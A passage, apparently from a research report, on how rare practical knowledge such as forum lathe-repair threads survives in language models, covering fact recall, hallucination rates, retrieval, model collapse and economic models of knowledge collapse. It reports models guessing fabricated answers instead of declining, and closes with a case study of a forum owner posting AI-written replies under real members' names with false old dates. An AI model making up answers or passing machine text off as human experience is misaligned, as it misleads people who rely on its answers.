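The researchers began with pages rejected by DCLM-fasttext, the quality filter described earlier that raised the share of forum text. Software looked for pairs of pages that gave different accounts of one fact, such as birth dates for Mother Teresa that were a day apart. The researchers kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported both accounts, and people checked the result. They then asked 32 models 1,094 such questions without giving the models any documents.

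The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts 52% of the time, gave only one 45% of the time, and failed completely on 2% of the questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave both accounts only about 5% of the time on average. Kimi K3, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were leading models in the summer of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

So a very large model has learned something about nearly all of these facts, even though a standard filter would have thrown out the pages they came from. That is encouraging for obscure web pages in general, but less so for minority views. Pan and colleagues counted the documents behind each account. Models were more likely to recall anything at all when the more common account had more documents. Each standard deviation increase in documents for the rarer account was associated with a chance of recalling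 both that was about 15 percentage points higher. These are correlations, and the counts come from a public collection of web pages, since most developers don't disclose their training data.

Thinking raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 points. It slightly lowered the rate in two of the smallest models, because their reasoning sometimes led them to treat one account as the consensus.

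Averaged across the models, complete answers were most common for people, organizations and events (39%) and rarest for consumer products and services (6%), the category closest to what many specialist forums discuss. For the taper on the lathe, the competing accounts would be "fit new springs" and "swing the headstock on its pin", and more owners have probably tried springs. The comparison isn't exact, because Pan and colleagues kept only accounts that an authoritative source supports, which would exclude a fix known from a single thread.

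### Guessing when knowledge runs out

A model that can't produce a fact can say so or make something up. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures which it does with a test called AA-Omniscience. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions and scores accuracy separately from the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model guesses on out of those it doesn't answer correctly.

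OpenAI's models guess often, though far less than they did a few months earlier. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest model, guessed 59% of the time, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had dropped from 92% to 51% in one generation of OpenAI models, although accuracy rose only modestly. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first on the test in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

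The rate can fall by 41 points while accuracy barely moves, so it seems to depend more on how a developer trains a model to behave than on how much the model knows. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' results page is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that knows very little and almost always declines to answer. The highest accuracy there is 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

For someone with an obscure question, a model that guesses less often is much more reliable, even if it knows no more. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 such questions correctly. If one guesses on 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are wrong. If the other guesses on 11%, it gives about four wrong answers, or 7% of its total.

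On a forum, most members who don't know an answer never reply, and when somebody guesses badly, another member often objects, as happened in the lathe thread. A chatbot's user gets one reply, usually with nobody else there to object to it. The rates above may not hold for lathes, because the first version of AA-Omniscience covered professional subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and no one has published a version about hobbies or repairs.

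### Rare facts and practical skill

Each test described so far measures whether a model knows a fact, and the detail about the pivot pin is also a fact. The repairer who shimmed the other lathe needed skill as well. He had to connect a thick spot at the left of a test cut with a worn stretch of the bed, choose which corner to raise, and decide when the result was good enough for that machine.

Examples from Badhe and colleagues suggest that models' general ability carries over only partly to rarely documented knowledge. Models do well on standard bar exams but often invent answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures. In one medical study, open-source models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs.

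The best comparison between models and human experts comes from laboratory troubleshooting, where models have scored higher on a written test. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions, many with pictures, about experiments that have gone wrong. Working virologists wrote them to cover the practical knowledge that laboratories rely on. Experts who could use the internet averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, now several generations old, scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts. Much of this knowledge is thought to pass from person to person at the bench. Either enough of it had reached the web for the model to learn, or the model could work it out from published science. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it is strong evidence against the idea that models fail wherever knowledge is tacit.

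Results in a laboratory were less impressive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group finished the whole series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Newer models might help more. The trial tested beginners, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot helps someone trained in lab work.

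The two results are consistent if much of the difficulty lies in noticing what matters. Whoever writes an exam question has already noticed the relevant symptom and put it into words or a picture. A beginner at the bench has to do this alone and may leave out the one detail that would have revealed the answer. The lathe owner described the taper precisely for several posts without realizing that it mattered which bolts were still tight. An experienced forum member knows to ask about this, and a chatbot can ask too, but it has to rely on what the beginner can see and feel.

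In farming, too, models do better on exams than on real cases. In *GPT-4 as an Agronomist Assistant?* (2023), GPT-4 answered 93% of agronomy exam questions correctly and outscored the human test takers it was compared with. *MIRAGE* (2025) uses questions that people sent to agricultural advisers, often with a photograph, and treats the advisers' replies as the correct answers. GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models in that test, correctly identified the plant, pest or disease less than half the time. The test didn't measure how often a second adviser would have agreed with the first. Both models are now old.

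Repair and craft have no well-known test of this kind. LPFQA, which Pan and colleagues mention, uses questions from professional forums, but like most tests of rare knowledge, it generally allows only one correct answer and doesn't measure whether anyone could carry it out. AI has done better at making old craft writing readable. Badhe and colleagues report that models come close to human accuracy when they correct transcriptions of handwritten manuscripts, some of which describe forgotten techniques, though they sometimes insert archaic letters from the wrong century. A useful test for repair would give a model and several mechanics the same faulty machine, let them all ask the owner questions, and count how many of the repairs still worked a month later. That would be expensive, which probably explains why most researchers use written questions.

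### Retrieval as a remedy

A common reply is that models don't need to remember rare facts because they can look them up. Kandpal and colleagues found good support for this. When they gave their models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts. The models even did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, a reversal of the usual pattern.

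They also tried a more realistic version, in which a search program called BM25 picked three paragraphs from Wikipedia. BM25 ranks text by the words it shares with the question, giving unusual words more weight. The models did better at every level of rarity, again with the largest gains on rare facts. BM25 was only slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for rare facts.

Retrieval also changes how much a forum's closure matters. A model that can search may lose almost nothing when the number of pages on a topic falls from 100 to 10, as long as one of the ten has the answer, but it can't retrieve the answer once the last page is gone. Retrieval therefore makes each closure less serious in a field with several active forums, but it makes a thread more important when its author is the only person who has ever written about a fault.

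The experiment can't show what happens when the page containing an answer is missing. Its questions came from a set that people had answered using Wikipedia, so every answer was on an open web page. The forums in earlier sections often have no such page. Digital Press is offline, Mapthematics blocks bots, ordinary Discord channels have no web pages, and Reddit plans to reserve most of its posts for members and paying customers.

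Badhe and colleagues describe events after a model's training as a separate long tail, since its training data contains no documents about them. Retrieval is the obvious remedy, but people now post so few questions on Stack Overflow that a search about a new programming tool may find little beyond its official documentation.

Even when the right page is open to search, the system needs the right query to find it. The lathe owner didn't know that the headstock swung on a pin, so the question wouldn't have included "pivot" or "pin". A search for a lathe that cuts a taper would bring up many general guides to alignment, while a person who knows the machine, or a model that has partly memorized the thread, would search for the headstock's mounting. Calderon and colleagues argue that stored knowledge stays important even for models that can search, because it makes answers faster and more fluent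 and lets a model combine facts from different places. The lathe example suggests that stored knowledge also helps a model decide what to search for, so a forum can be useful in training even if it is also open to search.

Recent AI agents reduce this problem. They can run dozens of searches, read a whole thread, detect that two posts disagree and request a photograph from the owner. They could well find the pivot pin where a single search would fail. But they still rely on what people have posted, and some of the pages they find may be false. They also request many more pages than a human reader would, and if that load leads more small forums to block outsiders, fewer pages could remain open to them.

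The published tests don't measure how much worse a search-enabled model's answers get when a forum goes offline, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could. Researchers could write questions from a forum's archived threads and ask the same model to answer them with and without access to the archive. Experienced members would then grade both sets of answers. The difference in grades would show how much of the forum's knowledge the model can't get elsewhere.

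## Machine-written text, chat logs and paid experts as substitutes for forum posts

If people post less on forums, AI developers will need other sources of practical knowledge. The cheapest is AI-generated text, which may replace forum posts without anyone planning it, because scrapers collect machine-written pages along with human ones. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models risks model collapse, in which the models' output loses quality and variety, starting with rare items.

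### Training models on their own output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a continuation for every 64-token block of the set, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m on the artificial data, had that copy write the next dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations.

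Every model trained on machine-written text predicted real Wikipedia text worse than the model trained on the real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. In another run, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real articles, and performance fell only slightly.

The set-up probably exaggerated the loss. The software chose words by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual wording. The main run also discarded all the real text after the first generation, which no developer has reason to do.

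### Why rare items go first

Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions the pivot pin under the lathe's headstock, and a developer trains a model on a random sample of 1,000 documents. Each document has a 999 in 1,000 chance of not mentioning the pin, so the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

An item found in one document in 100 would be missing from only about one such sample in 23,000.

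The risk then returns with each generation. If the pin appears three times in the first sample, it has only a 5% chance of vanishing from the second. If it appears once, it faces the 37% risk again, and if it is missing, no later sample can bring it back. Even if every model reproduced the frequencies in its training text perfectly, the pin would have roughly these chances of being gone:

| Generations | Chance that the item has disappeared |
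|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Shumailov and colleagues show that the long-run chance of loss is 1 minus the item's original frequency, or 99.9% here. Because the chance of loss depends on how many mentions the sample would contain on average, the much larger size of real training sets doesn't by itself protect rare items. An item that averages one mention is at the same risk in a sample of a trillion documents as in a sample of 1,000.

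### Keeping the real text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if developers add machine-written text to their existing training data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new dataset of the same size. Errors rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when all the earlier stories were kept. They also proved that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, keeping the earlier data holds the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

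The result is reassuring about average quality but is weaker evidence about rare items. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in a kindergartner's vocabulary, so the stories had few rare items to lose. In a similar test with pictures of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The later models' faces still varied in major features, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

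Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also worked on the children's stories, argue in *Position* that much of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from a catastrophic rise in average error to the disappearance of rare data. In one case, two teams looked at the same image generator, whose error had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and the other saw it as evidence that collapse can be avoided.

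Schaeffer and colleagues think the alarming predictions mostly come from unrealistic experiments. In practice, the internet's existing text remains available after a model is trained, datasets are growing, filters are improving, and the leading laboratories already hold copies of the web from before machine-written text was common. They predict that average performance will not collapse. They do expect models to lose some rare data, which matters more to a lathe owner than average performance, but they can't tell how much will be lost or how fast.

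### Results from 2026

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss of rare words directly. The main tests used a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, trained on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Le counted any word outside the 1,000 most common as rare and checked how many rare words were left in the training text after 12 generations.

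| Training text for each new model | Rare words left |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All earlier text, including the original | 100% |

The last figure is true almost by definition, since a collection that keeps the original text keeps its words. It doesn't show that the model still learns those words as machine-written text accumulates around them. The model's perplexity on human text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, had risen by about 30%.

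Chance alone explained the losses in this simple model. A calculation like the one for the pivot pin predicted the share of rare words left at every generation to within three percentage points. For OPT-125m, the calculation predicted that 33% of rare words would remain after ten generations of training on its own output, but 59% did. Every generation started again from the same copy of OPT-125m, so Le suspects that the extra words came from its original training.

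Filtering machine-written text by its resemblance to a reference sample made the loss worse. When Le kept only the half that most resembled a sample of the book, 2% of the rare words survived, compared with 20% when the choice was random. Favoring rare words instead kept 56% of them but made the text as a whole much worse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, proved a related result for organizations such as hospitals that can check synthetic data only against their own incomplete records. Such a filter removes whatever the reference lacks. Developers who choose web pages by their resemblance to a reference set face a similar problem with hobby forums.

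Training on machine-written text does not always cause model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in networks of models that learn from each other, a model can train entirely on another's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites work showing that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and a proof that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

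### An old archive with few new posts

An AI developer that copied many forums years ago but finds few new threads is in a situation closest to Gerstgrasser and colleagues' second experiment and the last row of Le's table. The lathe thread stays in its collection, so the detail about the pivot pin need not disappear.

This works only if the developer trains on the old text. If each generation adds as much machine-written text as the original archive contained, the archive makes up a tenth of the total after nine generations. A developer who then trained on a random tenth of the total would have a 10% chance of including any given old thread. The developer can avoid this by always including the archive, but a newcomer can't do that if the forums have since closed. This is one reason Shumailov and colleagues expect whoever collected first to have an advantage.

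Old text also goes out of date. Le's model describes this with two numbers. In each generation, new human text documents a share φ of the facts, and a share u of the facts change. The next model gets a fact right if new text covers it, or if the previous model had it right and it hasn't changed. If q is the share of facts the model gets right, then

next q = φ + (1 − φ)(1 − u) × q

In the long run q settles at φ / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − u)). This assumes that models copy old knowledge perfectly, which is the best case for an archive. The formula gives these long-run shares:

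| Facts that new text covers each generation | Nothing changes | 1% of facts change | 10% of facts change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |

A forum about obsolete lathes belongs near the first column, because the machines will never change, while programming belongs near the last. The formula probably overstates the loss because it assumes that new posts cover facts at random, when people are more likely to write about whatever has just changed. Le tested a version of the formula on language models with 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations. For facts that the training text mentioned less often, this version predicted accuracy and the rate of outdated answers to within three points on average. Models that inherited their predecessor's parameters remembered more when the facts stayed the same but gave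 more outdated answers when facts changed.

### What a substitute would have to do

An archive of old forum posts can't include threads about a machine released this year. To replace the missing posts, another source would have to cover small fields, show whether a fix lasted, and be open to people outside the company that holds it.

| Source | Covers small fields | Records what happened afterwards | Open to outsiders |
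|---|---|---|---|
| Forum threads | Yes, if enough owners find each other | Often | Yes, unless gated |
| Chat logs | Yes | Sometimes | Almost never |
| Paid experts | Rarely | Rarely | Mostly no |
| Manuals | Yes, if the maker wrote one | No | Often |
| Videos | Yes | Usually only until the machine runs | To watch, but not to copy in bulk |
| Synthetic text | Only where human text exists | No | Sometimes |
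| Agents' own tests | Where testing is cheap | Yes, for a short time | Seldom |

### Users' conversations with chatbots

Chat logs have by far the widest coverage. Economists at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke estimated in 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, and that 8.5% of them, or roughly 200 million, asked for how-to advice. Stack Overflow's users posted 108,563 questions in the whole month of ChatGPT's release. The numbers aren't directly comparable because one question can take many messages, but the logs almost certainly include questions on subjects as specialized as rare lathes.

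Chat logs contain fewer answers from knowledgeable people than forum posts do. The owner supplies measurements and symptoms, and the model writes the reply. If the advice fails, the owner may come back and complain, which would show the company that the advice was wrong. An owner who later traces the problem to the pivot pin without help has little reason to return and tell the chatbot. The economists' software judged satisfaction from the user's next message, which shows whether the user liked the answer but not whether the advice worked.

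Outsiders can almost never read people's conversations with chatbots. OpenAI may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, but it doesn't publish them. WildChat, a public set of a million conversations that researchers released in 2024, came from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to a chatbot.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the drop in Stack Overflow posts may mean that reasoning has moved into private chats rather than stopped. The difference matters a lot to the company that holds the chat logs, but other people with the same problem can't read the reasoning in either case.

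### Experts who write and grade for pay

AI companies now hire specialists to write examples and judge models' answers. Mercor, which recruits them, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 experts and paid them an average of over $85 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 one-hour write-ups of lathe faults would cost about $85,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. It is harder to know what to ask for, because a company can't commission an article on the pivot pin if nobody there has heard of it.

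Companies also tend to pay for expertise in fields where there is money. For GDPval, a 2025 test of models on real work, OpenAI hired people with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations. It chose jobs done mostly at a computer, with large total wages, in the biggest sectors of the US economy, so it included mechanical engineers but not machinists. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks. GDPval is a test, not training data, and contractors may well cover more trades in work that companies keep secret.

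Badhe and colleagues explain that developers usually tune a model with a small set of judgments from human graders, and that this set leans heavily toward common subjects. The tuning can teach the model to hedge on obscure questions or settle into a generic style that leaves out rare details. A grader at a desk also can't check whether a repair worked.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that the work of evaluating AI models has gone to young gig workers when it needs people with decades of experience. She proposes that senior practitioners check a model's answers in their field over long periods, with the authority to turn the failures they find into new standards and training material. This could supply some of what forum regulars provide for free. She writes about medicine, law, engineering and education, where employers could fund such posts. It is harder to see who would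 fund one in a hobby such as pigeon-keeping.

### Manuals and videos

Manuals cover many small fields, and AI developers have only recently begun to use them fully. In 2025 the AI company Hugging Face released FinePDFs, an open collection of 475 million documents from the web with about three trillion tokens. Manuals are usually PDFs, which earlier web collections mostly left out. But the manufacturer usually finishes a manual before owners discover the machine's faults.

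Repair videos can convey physical knowledge that a forum thread can barely record, such as how hard someone pulls on a wrench or how a bearing sounds when it is about to fail. A model that trains only on the transcripts loses most of this, because a sentence like "loosen this one first" doesn't identify the part without the picture. Repair videos also usually end when the machine runs. If the fault returns a month later, the only record may be a comment under the video.

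Anyone can watch a public YouTube video, but YouTube's terms forbid bulk downloading without permission. Google, which owns YouTube, doesn't face this obstacle. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Google was training its Gemini and Veo models on a subset of YouTube's videos. Uploaders can also delete their videos, as forum owners can delete threads.

### Text that models write for other models

Developers also make synthetic text on purpose. The American company Arcee AI trained its 2026 model Trinity Large on about 17 trillion tokens, more than eight trillion of them synthetic. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model on synthetic data alone. Findings about model collapse apply poorly to these methods, because developers select the material and usually base it on human text, often by having a model rewrite an existing page in several styles.

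Rewriting forum threads by machine could help with facts that a model has stored but can't recall, since one lathe thread could become 20 differently worded explanations. The developer still needs the original thread, and a careless rewrite could remove the failed attempts that made it useful. If the thread is wrong, all 20 versions will be wrong too.

The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, sort subjects by how easily a computer can check an answer. In board games, searches for faster algorithms and formal proofs, a program can test each attempt, so a model can discover things that no person has written. They think synthetic data can only supplement human text where checking is slow or expensive, as it is for most other writing. Lathe repair belongs in that group because no program can tell from a paragraph of advice whether the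 shaft will come out straight.

### Agents that test things themselves

An AI agent can get around this limit by trying the fix. A coding agent that suspects a library has a bug can install it, run it and read the error message. The agent doesn't need a Stack Overflow thread, so it may partly replace the beginners who used to find mistakes in the documentation for new tools. This works even for obscure software, as long as the agent can get a copy.

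Physical tests are possible but need expensive equipment. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making proteins without living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them and sent back the results. The cost of making the protein fell by 40%. Nobody has built a comparable laboratory for worn lathes. A chatbot can ask a lathe's owner to loosen a bolt and measure again, but this again depends on the owner reporting back.

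AI agents record results more reliably than people because their software logs every attempt, including the failures. But a one-minute test won't show that a plastic shim slowly deforms over a year. The logs also usually stay with the company or its customer. Even when an agent works on an open-source project, its fix may be published without the failed attempts that would have warned the next person.

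### Economic models of knowledge collapse

Forum posts help strangers, while most of these substitutes help the person who asked or the company that collects the data. Acemoglu and colleagues modeled mathematically how very good private advice could affect public knowledge.

In the model, every decision needs general knowledge, which a community shares, and context-specific knowledge about the case at hand. For the lathe, these are an understanding of what causes a taper and the facts about this particular headstock. A person who works on a problem learns about their own case and also adds a little to the general knowledge. They don't take that contribution into account, because nearly all the benefit goes to others. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who gains a lot from fixing a rare fault and very little from writing it up on Stack Overflow. An AI agent that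 gives good advice on the case removes the main reason for making the effort, so people add less to the general knowledge.

The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely the community understands its subject. It changes from one period to the next by this rule:

1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + λE) + Σ²

Here E is everyone's combined effort, λ is how much public knowledge each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes in a period. Effort raises X, and change makes part of the old knowledge obsolete.

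Knowledge (X) can collapse only if the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%, is above 4. When knowledge is already low, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people's actual effort falls only to a half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If it is 6, effort falls to an eighth, so knowledge shrinks further, which discourages people even more.

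With an elasticity above 4, a community can settle at a high level of knowledge or slide to zero, depending on where it starts. Once AI advice becomes accurate enough, the high level disappears and every community slides to zero. With an elasticity below 4, communities don't face this collapse, but better advice still lowers their stock of knowledge. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, people's welfare eventually falls if the advice keeps improving. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest adding noise to AI advice. If public knowledge had fallen too far, a regulator would first suspend the advice until that knowledge recovered.

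Larger communities can withstand more accurate AI because each person's effort helps more people. But for very large communities, the AI accuracy at which collapse becomes certain rises with the logarithm of the number of members, so squaring the membership only doubles it. If this holds for forums, small specialist ones are the most vulnerable, and growing won't protect them for long.

The model suits Stack Overflow better than a forum about old machines. If nothing about the subject changes, Σ² is zero and X can never fall, even if everyone stops contributing. The model also assumes that each community's public record survives forever, so it can't represent what happened to Digital Press, where knowledge became unavailable because one person deleted a server.

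### What the critics dispute

Kallel and El Louadi's main objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, although the whole result depends on it. It probably differs between fields, which a single number for everyone hides. Doctors keep learning because they need a license and can be sued, whereas somebody with a leaking pipe may stop trying as soon as a chatbot gives a good answer.

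They also object that AI adds nothing to general knowledge in the main model, although AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already added a great deal. AI could also help people turn a private fix into a public write-up. Acemoglu and colleagues considered versions of the model in which AI pools people's knowledge better or makes discoveries. In the version with AI discoveries, knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. Neither side has the evidence yet to tell whether AI adds more knowledge than it discourages people from producing.

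Kallel and El Louadi also doubt the proposed remedy, since no company wants to make its product worse and governments would struggle to agree on a limit. They note that people have feared mental decline since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, but they accept that AI may be different because it replaces reasoning as well as the storage of its results.

Robbins criticizes the model's assumption that everyone is alike, living for one period and working only for their own benefit. She compares the people it leaves out to grandmothers, who often spend their later years helping others survive. Experts like this don't stop teaching because AI has made their own problems easier, and if even a few of them keep contributing, knowledge can't fall to zero. Many forums rely on such people, including the retired machinist who answers every question about one make of lathe. But Robbins offers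 no evidence that they will stay, and on Stack Overflow the most established contributors have been leaving at an increasing rate.

In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer thinks the model in the paper he discusses is too optimistic because it leaves out companies that profit from predicting and steering what people do. He also believes that Britain's skilled trades have already lost much of their knowledge because employers had less reason to train workers who could easily leave. He gives no figures for this, but it would be a case of practical knowledge disappearing for reasons unrelated to AI.

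Other economic models lead to similar conclusions in different ways. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, a 2024 paper, argues that cheap AI answers could narrow what the public knows, because AI models favor typical views. Le supposes that people can either ask a model or pay to find out for themselves. If a correct answer is worth $100 and finding it costs $20, people will keep switching to the model until its accuracy falls to 80%, when both choices are equally good. The model's answers would then be least reliable on the questions that cost the most to investigate, such as a lathe problem that might require stripping down the whole machine.

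*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, compares one AI system that pools everybody's knowledge with several that each specialize in a topic. The specialized systems reliably improve what people learn, and replacing them with a single system makes learning worse on at least one topic. The researchers also find that a system that updates too quickly in response to people's beliefs can't be relied on to help. The comparison gives some support to tools trained on a single forum's archive.

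*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) proposes that an AI company rank its users' questions by how much a model would learn from the answers, then post the top ones on a public forum. The answers would be open to everyone, and experts would again have questions to respond to. The plan needs a forum that still has members, however, and in simulations the questions that taught the model most were often not the ones members liked to answer.

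## PhysicsForums and answers that no person wrote

The owner of a forum that is running out of members can also generate replies. The owner of PhysicsForums, a science discussion site, did this in 2023 and 2024, publishing the replies under real members' names with false dates, some more than 15 years in the past.

Greg Bernhardt founded PhysicsForums as a teenager in 2001. Its members mostly gave students hints on physics homework without doing the work for them. The site grew until 2012, then shrank as people moved to bigger sites such as Stack Exchange, and by 2025 only a small community was left. But its threads had stayed at the same addresses since 2003, so students could still find and read them.

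### How two bloggers found the posts

Hall of Dreams' *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory* is an investigation by two bloggers who didn't belong to the forum. It starts with a 2007 thread about the HP 50g, a discontinued graphing calculator. A member called ravenprp had posted a reply describing its writer as a language model developed by OpenAI, which was not founded until 2015.

According to ravenprp's profile, he wrote 2,891 posts between joining in September 2006 and last logging in seven months later, or more than 13 a day. The posts were dated from three years before he joined to a year after his last login. In them he described himself as a mechanical engineering student, a university teacher, a biologist and a hiring manager at a chemical plant. A 2019 Wayback Machine copy of his profile listed only 74 posts, written by a real electrical engineering student who wanted advice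 on textbooks and circuit problems. Somebody had since added the other 2,817, including a reply in which ravenprp answered his own question as a computer professional.

To find out how far this went, the bloggers plotted the numbers and dates of 30,000 randomly chosen posts and looked for ones out of order. The forum software numbers posts in the order they are added, so a post with a higher number should have a later date. If a post dated 2007 has a number between those of two posts from October 2023, somebody added it in October 2023.

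Some of the posts had innocent explanations. In 2022 PhysicsForums had absorbed another forum's archive of about 150,000 posts and kept their original dates, and moderators sometimes split threads or restore deleted posts. Excluding these, the bloggers estimated that about 115,000 posts were machine-written, added in bursts between March 2023 and February 2024. At least 110 accounts were affected, including Bernhardt's own, where machine-written text wrongly stated that 0.999… does not equal 1.

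The numbering shows only that someone inserted posts late. The evidence that a language model wrote them comes from reading examples and from Bernhardt, who later admitted it but did not confirm the total.

### What the owner said

Bernhardt first told the bloggers that he had tried AI answers from "test accounts" but that the answers had not been good enough, and he asked them to report any he had missed. When they asked again, he described an internal test of a bot that would answer threads left without a reply for more than a year.

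Members came across the investigation in February 2025, and pines-demon asked others to look at it in *Allegations of AI misuse in PF*. Bernhardt apologized in *Official Response to "Allegations of AI misuse in PF"* for "a serious mistake" that he said no other staff had known about. He had wanted to add to thin threads while activity was falling. The bot had posted from real accounts that he took for decade-old spam accounts, though he could not be certain. He said he had removed all the AI features and that they would not return.

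Parts of the apology don't fit the evidence. Bernhardt wrote that the experiments took place over the past several months, but the first insertions were almost two years old. Ravenprp was a student, not a spammer. The bot was supposed to answer threads with no replies, but the HP 50g thread seems to have already had a short human reply. The forum's software no longer linked the added posts to their supposed writers' profiles, where the impossible dates would have been easy to notice.

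The site had also attached AI-written lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) to closed threads, and showed them only to visitors who were not logged in. AxelBoldt complained in *Low-quality FAQ sections on closed threads* that they were terrible, and members suspected they were meant to attract search engines. The regulars were the most likely to spot mistakes, but they were usually logged in, so they rarely saw the FAQs. Search engines and scrapers normally read a site as logged-out visitors do, so they received the version with the FAQs.

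One member had noticed in November 2024 that an account last used in 2012 had posted in 2022, but the others blamed a database fault.

Most members who replied to the apology were forgiving, but they disagreed about AI. One thought that filling the gaps with bots would only make the forum die sooner. Another pointed out that each unanswered question came from a person who needed help, and suggested publishing AI replies once the forum's experts had scored them highly enough.

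In *PF Style 2026*, Bernhardt appears to blame AI chat for the forum's continuing troubles, saying that it "has greatly harmed participation". By March 2026, the thread with AxelBoldt's complaint opened with a summary labelled "AI Thread Summary", despite the promise that such features would not return.

### Why a false name does more harm than a labelled AI answer

The HP 50g thread had 606 words when the bloggers counted them. People had written 49, AI had written 523, and the other 34 were links to science news. The only true fact in Ravenprp's reply was that HP has a Connectivity Kit, software for linking the calculator to a computer. The FAQ described functions called GET and PUT in an "HP 50g Spreadsheet" that the manual never mentions, and the summary at the top repeated the mistake.

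The AI-written reply appeared under ravenprp's name with a 2007 date, which suggested that an owner had written it when the calculator was new. If the site had labelled it as AI, readers would have known that it wasn't based on using the calculator, and could have checked the manual. They could not ask the real ravenprp, who had not logged in since 2007 and had no way of knowing what the site was publishing under his name.

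False names also make one source look like many. If five members report that the same repair worked, a reader can reasonably think that five people tried it, when one program may have written all five posts and perhaps nobody tried the repair. Honest members lose credibility too, because a reader who knows about the fakes can't tell which posts to trust.

The added posts made up only 1.6% of the site's total, or 3% of its words outside the summaries and FAQs. But Bernhardt aimed them at threads with few or no replies, where rare questions usually end up. Someone with an unusual problem therefore had a much higher chance than 1.6% of finding a fake answer, and it may have been the only answer in the thread.

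Discourse (2026), the forum software company, says that AI models are more likely to cite pages with similar signs of trustworthiness, such as timestamps, marked solutions and visible expertise. The company has an interest in saying so and cites no test, but a system that did work this way would have rated ravenprp's posts as trustworthy.

False dates can also contaminate training data. A developer who wants only human writing might keep forum posts dated before ChatGPT's release. If the developer copied PhysicsForums in 2024, that rule would let in thousands of machine-written posts dated 2007. The developer could avoid this by filtering on the date of the copy instead, since no copy made before March 2023 can contain those posts. Bernhardt could clean his own site but not the copies others had already made.

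### Invented experience elsewhere

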